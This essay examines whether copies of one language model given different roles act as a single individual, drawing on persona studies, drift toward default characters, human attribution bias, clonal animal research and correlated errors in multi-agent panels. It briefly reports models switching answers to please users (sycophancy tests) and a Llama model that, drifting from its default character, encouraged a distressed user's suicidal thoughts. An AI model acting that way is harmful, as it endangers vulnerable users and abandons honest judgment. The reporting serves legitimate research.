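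Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 models questionnaires on the Big Five and self-regulation (roughly, self-control), then tested them on behaviors that psychologists had already linked to traits. In a card game that measures risk-taking, the models decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that some carried penalties. In a test of sycophancy, they answered a moral dilemma and then saw it again with a user's conflicting opinion, and the researchers recorded whether they switched. Other tasks measured social bias and how well a model's confidence matched its accuracy.

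Only about 24 percent of the links between a self-reported trait and a behavior were statistically significant. Of those, 52 percent went in the direction found in people, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. The largest Qwen model reached 82 percent and was the only model that did clearly better than chance.

These results are weaker evidence than they look, because the single-model studies compare repeated runs of the same model under slightly different settings. Psychologists who report a correlation of .30 compare different people. The human version of a single-model test would be to check whether Finn takes more risks on days when he rates himself higher on extraversion. There is little reason to expect a strong correlation there, since most of the variation in such scores is chance. Zhao and colleagues compared different models, which is closer to the human test, and they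 also found very little connection.

The group also tested persona prompts by telling the models to be agreeable or to have good self-regulation. They then calculated how well a model's scores predicted whether it had been given the persona. In a typical analysis, each extra standard deviation of self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that the model had the agreeable persona by about 50, while each extra standard deviation of sycophancy multiplied them by only 1.03. The agreeable persona's effect on sycophancy ranged from none to a small increase, depending on its wording. The self-regulation persona had no reliable effect on risk-taking.

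Persona prompts can change what models do as well as what they report about themselves. An agreeable person may let a colleague choose the restaurant without changing her mind about a moral dilemma, so sycophancy of this kind may be a poor test of the prompt. The refund negotiations gave an agreeable buyer something to concede, and there the persona changed behavior a great deal. *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents* (2026) found that even a persona with no bearing on the task can change how well an agent does it. GPT-4o-mini's performance fell by as much as 19 percent when the prompt gave it a racial identity, while performance on database and operating system tasks usually changed by 2 to 5 percent.

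*ANIMASK* (2026) used a more direct method to separate the persona from the model. Six models played characters in simulated stories, and at 2,824 decision points per model, the researchers compared the character's choice with the one the same model made without the persona. Characters often did what their personas called for, but much of this was because the model would have done the same anyway. The persona changed Gemini's choices very little because Gemini's default was already close to what most personas required.

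One character in those stories, Isolde Varne, has a persona that puts her own supremacy above any moral limit. At a point where the persona calls for force, she backs down and acts more cautiously, as the model does without the persona. A character can describe itself accurately in an interview and still act as the model would by default. So prompt writers should check what the character does in a scene as well as how it answers questions about itself.

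### Drift toward the default character and away from it

Researchers can also look for the underlying model's traits by keeping it in a role through a long conversation. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, had seven models play eight fictional characters, including the computer HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat, in conversations of more than 100 rounds. In some conversations, the user interviewed the character about itself, while in others the user asked for ordinary help, such as a shortbread recipe or a plan for four days in Lyon. The researchers then cut the conversations off at various points and asked the same test questions at each point.

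The characters faded as the conversations went on, and faster when the user wanted ordinary help. The models' Big Five scores moved away from the character's and toward those of the same model with no role. By the end, the researchers also found 41 percent fewer of the words and phrases that set a character's answers apart from the model's default answers. Early on, Gemma 3 playing Lestat answered with evident relish when asked how to hurt someone, but after 102 rounds of interview it refused.

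This goes further than the 18-turn decline in *Stable Personas*, because it shows where the models end up. They returned to their defaults rather than becoming erratic or picking up another character, which suggests that the default character is what remains when the prompt's influence weakens. Larger models held their roles better, but none held them completely. Conversations this long are very rare in practice, and the company could repeat the role prompt every few rounds.

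The drift doesn't yet show that each model has its own personality. Luz de Araujo and colleagues compared each character with the default of the model that played it. If all seven models have similar defaults, they could all be drifting toward the same polite assistant. To show that a model has its own personality, a researcher would need to find, for example, that Gemma's Lestat, after drifting, resembles Gemma's default more than it resembles Qwen's.

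Some evidence suggests that different models have similar default characters. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three models play 275 roles and recorded their internal activity. The main direction along which the roles differed was nearly the same in all three models. Parts such as ghost and bard were at one end, and jobs such as reviewer and consultant were at the other. Each model's default character was close to the edge of the consultant end, so being like a consultant can't distinguish one of these models from the others. The researchers also found smaller differences. Gemma's default was closest to traits such as calm and methodical, and Llama's to traits such as patient and diplomatic.

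Lu and colleagues also found that some conversations move a model away from its default character. In one, a simulated user in emotional distress talked with Llama 3.3 70B, and the model's internal activity moved steadily away from the pattern typical of the assistant. The model eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts. Questions that pressed a model to reflect on its own nature had a similar effect, while programming and other well-defined tasks kept it near its default. When the researchers held the internal activity within its normal range, harmful answers became less common. They conclude that training ties models only loosely to the default character.

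So a model doesn't always return to its default character, and how strong that default appears depends on which conversations a researcher samples. Most of the 12 task types in Zhao and colleagues' agent records are programming and similar well-defined work, which keeps models in their default character. The researchers might have found much less consistency across tasks if they had included distressed users or theatrical roles.

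### Values across many roles

Some researchers have looked for stable values by giving one model hundreds of roles. In *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and Cho (2024) generated random people from lists of demographic facts, such as a divorced 33-year-old farm manager on the highest income level who was born in Macao and lived in Italy. Seven models answered questionnaires about morality and values as 200 such people. On average, about 60 percent of a model's answers to a question across these roles were the same option out of six.

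The models' answers varied least on harm and fairness, where about 90 percent fell on two neighboring options, compared with 62 to 68 percent on loyalty, authority and purity. Religion had a large effect on some answers. For example, the average score for valuing tradition was 2.48 out of 6 for people with no religion and 4.32 for Orthodox Christians.

Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with new sets of 200 personas and found correlations of about .99 between the sets, which they took as evidence that the pattern lies in the model and not in the personas. If these are correlations between averages, as they seem to be, the evidence is weaker. By the Spearman–Brown formula, averages over 200 personas will correlate .99 even if the answers of any two personas correlate only .35, so individual roles could differ a great deal and still produce nearly the same averages each time.

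Comparing models' answers with and without a persona gives better evidence of persistent traits. A model's ranking of its values without a persona correlated .90 to .98 with its average ranking across personas. But this correlation also describes an average across roles, and a company that uses a model only as an auditor needs to know how it behaves in that role. All seven models' answers about harm and fairness also changed little across personas, so this stability doesn't distinguish one model from another. And a persona's age and marital status give little reason to change an answer about hurting a defenseless animal.

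*Stick to your Role!*, also from 2024, treated each simulated character as an individual and measured whether the characters kept their rank order on personal values. It found no such stability in the chat versions of Llama 2. A model can therefore be steady on average while the characters it plays change rank. The models in both studies are now old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

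In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) tested 15 newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4. Each model played 100 characters and, as each character, answered 30 moral questions ten times on a scale from 0 to 5. The researchers calculated each model's susceptibility and robustness. Susceptibility is the standard deviation of a model's average answer to a question across characters. Robustness is 1 divided by the typical standard deviation of a character's repeated answers to the same question.

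Changing the character moved every model's answers by fairly similar amounts, with susceptibility ranging from .66 to 1.04 points. Robustness differed much more. Repeated answers varied by less than .01 of a point for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had a robustness of about 108, and by about .30 of a point for Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3, which had a robustness of about 3.3. The model's developer accounted for 96 percent of the variance in robustness, measured on a logarithmic scale. Costa and colleagues infer that robustness comes mostly from the later stages of training, although they compared finished models and not the same model at different stages.

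How consistently a model plays its assigned roles is a good candidate for a trait of the underlying model. Models differ in this consistency, and the difference appears across 100 characters taken together. It doesn't amount to much of a personality, though, because it measures only how little an answer changes when the prompt stays the same, and the researchers had set the randomness of the models' word choice very low. A separate test is needed to show whether Claude is also more consistent than Grok within each kind of role, or in tasks other than a questionnaire.

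None of the studies discussed here correlates models' behavior in one role with their behavior in another. Zhao and colleagues' second filter would do this if researchers put roles in the columns instead of tasks. Models might, for example, keep the same rank order on a feature such as stating a plan before acting, whether they work as auditors, critics or engineers. Until someone runs that test, the evidence for traits that persist across roles consists of averages over many roles and drift toward the default.

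### Reading character from assigned behavior

When people watch someone carry out an assignment, they tend to think it reflects that person's character. In 1967, Edward Jones and Victor Harris had students at Duke University read essays for or against Fidel Castro's Cuba and estimate the writers' true views on a scale from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly in favor). Some readers learned that the writer had chosen the side, and others that an instructor had assigned it.

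| | Essay for Castro | Essay against Castro | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer chose the side | 59.6 | 17.4 | 42.2 |
| Instructor assigned the side | 44.1 | 22.9 | 21.2 |

Readers took the assignment into account, but the gap shrank only by half. They still thought people told to defend Castro liked him more than people told to attack him did.

In 1977, Lee Ross, Teresa Amabile and Julia Steinmetz showed that a role can mislead people even when it doesn't tell anyone what to say. They randomly assigned Stanford students to be quizmasters or contestants. Each quizmaster wrote ten hard questions on any subject they knew about, and the contestants typically got about four right. Observers who knew about this arrangement then rated both students' general knowledge on a scale where 50 was average for a Stanford student. They gave quizmasters about 82 and contestants about 49. The contestants also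 thought the quizmasters were more knowledgeable than themselves. The ratings would presumably have swapped if the students had swapped roles.

Later research supports the essay result but not every claim based on it. In 2018, the replication project Many Labs 2 ran a version of the essay task in many countries, and readers again strongly attributed the assigned views to the writers. Incheol Choi and Richard Nisbett found in 1998 that Korean students made the same mistake as Americans, but made it less after experiencing what it was like to write an assigned essay. A related idea is that people explain others' behavior by character and their own by circumstances, but when Bertram Malle combined 173 studies of it in 2006, he found almost no difference overall.

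The readers' inference has some basis. Someone who hates Castro may write a flat essay in his defense, so a lively one is some evidence of sympathy. It is much weaker evidence when the writer is a language model, which can write a lively essay for either side on request.

A manager who reads the fifty copies' transcripts can easily make both mistakes. The critic copy finds flaws in the engineer copy's plan, so the critic looks sharper, as the quizmaster did. But the critic only had to attack a plan, not produce one, and the same weights would produce both the plan and the objections if the copies swapped roles. Likewise, if the auditor copy is prompted to be suspicious, its accusations are weak evidence about the model.

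The opposite mistake is to attribute the model's default behavior to the role. The table below uses invented results to show how many expense claims two models each send back after checking 20.

| | No role | "You are an auditor" |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 12 | 13 |
| Model B | 5 | 13 |

A manager who sees only the auditors would find them equally strict and might attribute the strictness of both to the prompt. That would be right for Model B, where the prompt added eight items, but Model A was already strict and the prompt added only one. If the manager now tells both copies to be easygoing advisers, Model A may still send back a dozen claims, and the manager may conclude that advisers are stricter than expected. *ANIMASK* found the same ambiguity in its characters, who often followed their personas only because the model's default behavior already matched them.

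The manager can run the same claims through the model again without the role, whereas social psychologists couldn't find out what an essay writer would have written without the assignment or any memory of it. If the model is still strict, comparing its results with those of a second model, also run without the role, shows whether the strictness is particular to the first model or common to both.

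## Where copies of a model differ from people

Nora the accountant is strict at work on Monday and easygoing at a barbecue on Saturday, but she is still one person. She has one brain, and on Saturday she remembers Monday. She chose to go to the barbecue, and she may still be annoyed about a missing receipt when she arrives. The company's auditor copy and critic copy share their weights but have almost none of these other connections. They run at the same time, and neither knows what the other has done. These differences count against the argument for treating roles as situations, which concludes that copies in different roles are one individual in the same way Nora is.

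### Sharing weights and sharing genes

One argument for treating the copies as a single individual is that they are interchangeable. If the company swapped the auditor's and the critic's inputs, each copy would do what the other had been doing, apart from randomness in sampling. Two accountants given each other's work would still do it in their own ways.

The best reply is that identical twins share their genes and are still two people with noticeably different personalities. In *Identical genetic influences underpin behavior problems in adolescence and basic traits*, identical twins' scores correlated .39 for extraversion, .36 for openness, .29 for neuroticism and .27 for agreeableness. Imperfect questionnaires explain part of the gap between these figures and 1. If people's scores on an extraversion test correlate only .75 when they take it twice, we can't expect twins' scores to correlate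 more than .75, but .39 is still far below that.

Schwaba, Nivard and colleagues (2025) report in *Personality Genomics* that genes account for roughly 30 to 60 percent of the variance in personality, and that growing up in the same home typically does not make people more alike. The remaining 40 to 70 percent covers measurement error and differences found even between twins who grew up together.

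A common origin doesn't make two beings one individual. Weights are a poor match for genes, though, because genes guide the growth of a brain that hasn't learned anything yet, while a company copies a model after training. A closer comparison would be a machine that duplicates an adult employee, Nora, with her memories, her habits and her mistaken idea about depreciation. The two Noras would be separate individuals, but a manager who asked both about the accounts on the first morning would learn hardly more than from asking one. The manager mostly cares about the number of independent opinions, which can be smaller than the number of individuals.

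### How clones become individuals

Experiments with animals suggest how the two Noras would drift apart over time. Freund and colleagues (2013; annotated in Science in the Classroom's *New neurons stand out from the crowd*) kept 40 genetically near-identical mice in one large cage with several levels. For three months, 20 antennas tracked a tag in each mouse's neck. The researchers measured "roaming entropy", which is high for a mouse that spreads its time evenly over the cage and low for one that keeps to a few spots.

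Researchers added up each mouse's roaming scores over four successive periods, and the variance of the totals grew 22-fold. Adding the scores could account for most of that increase, because if every mouse had kept its early level, the totals would have ended up four times as far apart, making their variance 16 times as large. But the growth in a mouse's total wasn't reliably related to its first-period score, so many of the differences must have developed later. The mice that roamed more widely also had more new neurons in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory (r = .46). *Individual behavioral trajectories shape whole-brain connectivity in mice* followed 38 mice for 12 weeks and again found growing differences.

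The mice lived together, so some may have kept out of others' way. Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2017), in *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions*, addressed this using the Amazon molly, an all-female fish whose offspring are clones. They separated some fish at birth and others after 7 or 28 days in a group. At seven weeks, they measured how far each fish swam in five minutes, and repeated the test three times. Differences between individuals accounted for about 30 percent of the variance, whether or not the fish had grown up with others. Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2026), in *Author Correction*, reported that they had matched body sizes to the wrong fish, but the main results held after they fixed the error.

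Some of the differences between clones start very early. Laskowski, Bierbach and colleagues (2022), in *The emergence and development of behavioral individuality in clonal fish*, photographed 26 separated clones every three seconds during the day for ten weeks. On the first day of life, differences between fish already accounted for 65 percent of the variance in hourly swimming speed. These differences grew over the ten weeks, and a fish's speed in the first week predicted its speed in the tenth.

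Researchers have two main explanations. Plomin (2024), in *Nonshared environment*, suspects random noise inside the body, such as chance differences in how nerve cells connect. He points out that after three decades, researchers can trace only 1 or 2 percent of the variance in people's mental health problems to outside events that affect siblings differently, such as unequal treatment by parents. The other explanation is feedback, in which a slightly bolder mouse visits more of the cage, its experiences change its brain, and it becomes bolder still. *Selective increases in inter-individual variability in response to environmental enrichment* proposes a mechanism of this kind. The newborn fish fit the first explanation better and the slowly diverging mice fit the second, so both may be right.

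On either explanation, clones become individuals because small random differences arise and something in the body preserves them. Copies of a model also vary by chance, and the differences can last within a conversation because each copy's earlier output stays in its input. An auditor copy that happens to begin with "This claim looks suspicious" will probably keep treating the claim as suspicious. But the weights stay the same, so the difference disappears in a new conversation. If the company tested fifty copies with the same prompt four times each, in fresh conversations, the true share of variance between copies would be zero, compared with about 30 percent for the fish.

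A role prompt does give copies of a model lasting differences, but these come from the prompt. Mathejczyk, Knief and colleagues (2026), in *Individuality across environmental context in Drosophila melanogaster*, examined the person–situation debate in fruit flies. When they raised the temperature, the flies became more active on average but largely kept their ranking in walking speed (r = .81). When they moved the flies from a round arena to a Y-shaped maze, the correlation fell to .09. A fly, like a person, can therefore lose its rank in a new situation, but it still brings something of its own to each one. Copies of a model do not, so an auditor and a critic run on the same copy have no more in common than an auditor and a critic run on different copies.

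### Memory, choice and leftover habits

A copy that starts a new conversation has no record of the last one unless somebody supplies it. This alone doesn't decisively separate copies from people, because a person's character doesn't depend on remembering events. In 1993, Endel Tulving described K.C., a Canadian man who, after a motorcycle accident, could not recall any episode of his life but still described his own personality much as his mother described it. K.C.'s own life had shaped his brain, whereas a copy's weights hold the results of training, which every copy shares, and nothing from the copy's own work.

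People also choose many of their situations and change the ones they are in. Someone who enjoys parties goes to more of them and may become more outgoing, whereas the company chooses which receipts each copy gets. The contrast is weaker for an agent that can open files and send emails. A suspicious auditor copy may request more documents and so find more to be suspicious about, and its sharp questions may make the staff answer defensively. Over a long task, this feedback could work much like the feedback in the mice, though it stops when the task ends unless the agent keeps a record.

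If the company promotes Finn from critic to auditor, he will bring some of his old habits, and nobody can delete his history. A manager can give a copy of a model the same promotion by replacing one sentence in its prompt, but she must also clear the conversation to fully remove the old role's influence. Otherwise, the new auditor receives the critic's objections as its own earlier words and may continue in the same style.

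This makes the last step of the argument harder to accept in its ordinary sense. Nora continues from one situation to the next, but no one continues from the auditor's conversation to the critic's. The two copies are one individual only if "individual" means a set of tendencies that both start with. That is close to what personality psychologists mean by traits, but it leaves out most of what makes Nora's week part of one life.

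### Agents with lasting memory

Some agents save notes at the end of a task and read them before the next one. These notes can preserve chance differences, so copies with separate notes could become individuals, as clones do.

Suppose each auditor copy starts with two notes about borderline expense claims, one recording a claim it sent back and the other a claim it approved. For every new borderline claim, the copy picks one of its notes at random and does the same again. Half the copies save each decision as a new note, and the other half never save anything. After ten claims, the copies would divide as follows:

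| Claims sent back, out of ten | Copies that save nothing | Copies that save every decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 5% | 27% |
| 3 to 7 | 89% | 45% |
| 8 to 10 | 5% | 27% |

Among the copies that save their decisions, every total from zero to ten is equally likely. Chance differences in the first few decisions make one copy strict and another lenient. The copies then stay that way, because each newly saved decision has less influence as the record grows. In the long run, a third of the variance in single decisions is between copies, even though they have the same weights, role and kind of claims.

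Mathematicians call this process Pólya's urn, and real agents may not follow it. An agent that writes "company policy requires a receipt above $50" in its notes will become more like any other copy that finds the same policy. Summaries also lose detail, so the effects of early accidents might fade. None of the experiments described here ran copies with separate memories for long enough to show whether they diverge.

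The company could find out by giving fifty copies the same role, letting each keep its own notes for several months, and then testing them all twice on the same new claims. If the same copies were strict both times, the company could swap their notes with those of other copies, which biologists can't do with fish. If the strictness moved with the notes, that would show that the notes cause the differences between copies.

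Even a copy with a distinctive memory would differ from a person. The company could restore last month's notes, merge two copies' notes, or give the strictest copy's notes to all fifty. The same weights would also interpret every set of notes, so if the model misunderstands depreciation, all fifty copies may still misunderstand it after separate careers in auditing.

### Whether roles widen the range of answers

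Most of the experiments concern copies without lasting memory, and many only measure how varied the copies' answers are. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked more than 70 models 100 open-ended questions, 50 times each, without assigning roles. They compared the answers using a program that turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with related meanings. Its similarity score is about .1 for answers to unrelated questions and 1 for identical texts. In 79 percent of cases, a model's 50 answers to a question had an average similarity above .8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages of .71 to .82. Two Qwen models produced the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

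These scores make the answers look more alike than they are. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reports that answers to the same question typically had a similarity of .70 to .72 even when they expressed different ideas. "Time is a river" and "time is a thief", for example, score fairly high because both are short metaphors about time. Between 20 and 32 percent of the pairs of answers with different ideas scored above .8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs did so two to three times as often, so some of the repetition is real. Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 metaphors for time from 15 models, and 80.5 percent of them used a river.

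People might be just as repetitive, because the river is one of the oldest metaphors for time. Neither group has a human comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human responses online but suspected that most of the submissions came from language models.

They did find that a role can widen the range of answers. One prompt began, "You are a poet known for startling, unexpected imagery that avoids clichés." They measured the spread of the answers with effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions in which the lists of numbers vary. The poet role raised the effective rank from 17 to 29 within a typical model, and from 44 to 120 with all 15 models pooled.

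The effect on ideas was smaller. Another model sorted the answers by their main idea, and the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance. Among the answers that the model could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48 to about 35 percent. But the model failed to classify 20 percent of the ordinary answers and about 40 percent of those under the strongest prompts, so the comparison isn't very reliable.

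It's also unclear how much the role contributed, because a prompt that assigned no role and asked for an original metaphor without clichés widened the spread too. The experiment shows that a prompt can move a model away from its usual answers. But every copy received the same poet role, so the experiment doesn't show that the roles of auditor, critic and engineer would move copies in different directions.

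In *Reach Into The CHOIR*, Wigler and Tsfasman (2026), of the company LoveMind AI, varied the roles by giving nine models five personality profiles each. They asked for ranked lists of answers to Jiang and colleagues' 100 questions and grouped items with the same meaning. A program then identified the right model from the lists 88 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for guessing. Within a single model, it identified the right profile 32 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

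This doesn't conflict with the 92 percent persona share in *Stable Personas*, where the prompts and the questionnaire covered the same symptoms. A personality profile has much less to do with a model's list of good story titles. On this evidence, a company would get more varied ideas from nine models than from five personalities. In the idea-generation study, groups that mixed three models likewise outdid groups built on one.

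Different models also wrote more similar lists on 82 of the 100 questions when given the same profile than when given none. So a company that buys three models and gives them all the profile of a cautious auditor may lose some of the variety it paid for. Agreement on the broadest questions was still low, rising from .03 to .11 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings.

Roles that stand for groups of people can narrow the range in another way. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (2024) compared four models with 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities and reports that models flatten groups, portraying their members as more alike than they are. Fifty copies told to answer as fifty women might therefore disagree with one another less than fifty women would. The models tested are now old, but the argument is about how developers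 train models, so newer ones could have the same problem.

More detailed roles may help. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), roles based on people's values came closer to real survey answers on most questions than roles that named only a country. But the error measure depends on the average answer, and a simulation could get a country's average right while its simulated citizens still agreed with one another too much.

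### An error that every copy shares

Suppose roles did produce widely different answers. The copies could still all be wrong in the same direction. Imagine that the company asks its fifty copies to estimate how much money it loses to fraud, in thousands of dollars, and that each copy's error has two parts:

error = shared error + role error

The shared error comes from the weights and is the same for every copy on a given case. The role error differs from copy to copy, since a skeptic guesses high and an optimist guesses low. Suppose that, over many cases, these errors average zero and are uncorrelated with one another. If errors are measured in thousands of dollars, and the shared error has a variance of 9 and each role error a variance of 16, a single copy has an error variance of 9 + 16 = 25, so it is typically off by $5,000.

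Averaging fifty copies divides the role variance by fifty but leaves the shared variance unchanged, so the average has an error variance of 9 + 16/50 = 9.32. The average of fifty independent judges, each as inaccurate as one copy, would have an error variance of 25/50 = 0.5.

| Number of estimates averaged | Copies of one model | Independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 |
| 5 | 12.2 | 5 |
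| 50 | 9.32 | 0.5 |
| 500 | 9.03 | 0.05 |

The average of the fifty copies is typically off by about $3,050, and the average of the fifty judges by about $700. The copies' average is only as accurate as that of 2.7 independent judges (25 / 9.32), and adding more roles could not raise this number above 2.8.

A manager can't detect an error the copies share by looking at how much they disagree. If the true loss is $20,000 and the shared error is $3,000, the estimates center on $23,000. If the shared error is $30,000, they center on $50,000 with exactly the same spread. In both cases, an analyst who divided up the variance would attribute all of it to the roles, so a large variance share for roles is not evidence that the copies are independent. To detect a shared error, the company needs cases where it knows the right answer, or judges who don't share the copies' weights.

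Human judges aren't fully independent either. Fifty accountants who learned from the same textbook in the same country will make some of the same mistakes. If 4 of their 25 units of error variance were shared, their average would have a variance of 4 + 21/50 = 4.42, and they would be equivalent to about 5.7 independent judges, twice as many as the copies.

Mixing models helps to the extent that their errors differ. Suppose that 4 of the 9 units of shared variance are common to all models, perhaps because they were trained on much the same text, and the other 5 are specific to each model. The average over five models with ten copies each would then have a variance of 4 + 5/5 + 16/50 = 5.32. All these figures are invented, and only experiments can show how much of the variance is common to all models on real tasks.

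Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, tested a panel much like the company's. Three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat played a skeptic, an advocate and a domain expert. Each judged whether some evidence supported a claim, saw the others' arguments, and judged again. A fixed rule, mostly a majority vote, produced the verdict. The copies' errors were strongly correlated, especially those of the advocate and the expert, and the second round of arguments typically added little new.

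The panel's results ranged from 8.5 percentage points better than a single GPT-5 mini on one set of claims to 4.4 points worse on another. The panel ran on a different model, so the debate may not have caused the gain. Ji also compared the panel with a single reasoning model on the claims where it had gained 8.5 points, and the panel did 1.3 points worse.

The roles did affect the verdicts. The panel tended to reject more claims when the skeptic spoke first and to accept more when the advocate did. Moving the threshold for accepting claims this way helps when a panel has been too strict or too lenient, but it gives the copies no new information about the evidence.

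Ji also had a program rewrite the role prompts to see whether poor wording was to blame. The best rewrite gained 5 or 6 points on 120 fresh claims, though with seven attempts the gain might be luck. The panel still got the same 49 of the 120 claims wrong under every version. If the original and the seven rewrites had each missed 60 claims independently, we would expect all eight to miss only .47 claims in common (120 × .5⁸).

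Some claims are harder than others, and a few may have had the wrong official answer, so people or other models might have missed many of the same 49. Ji didn't try a panel of different models. Running one on those claims would show how many of the errors come from GPT-5.5 and how many from the claims themselves.
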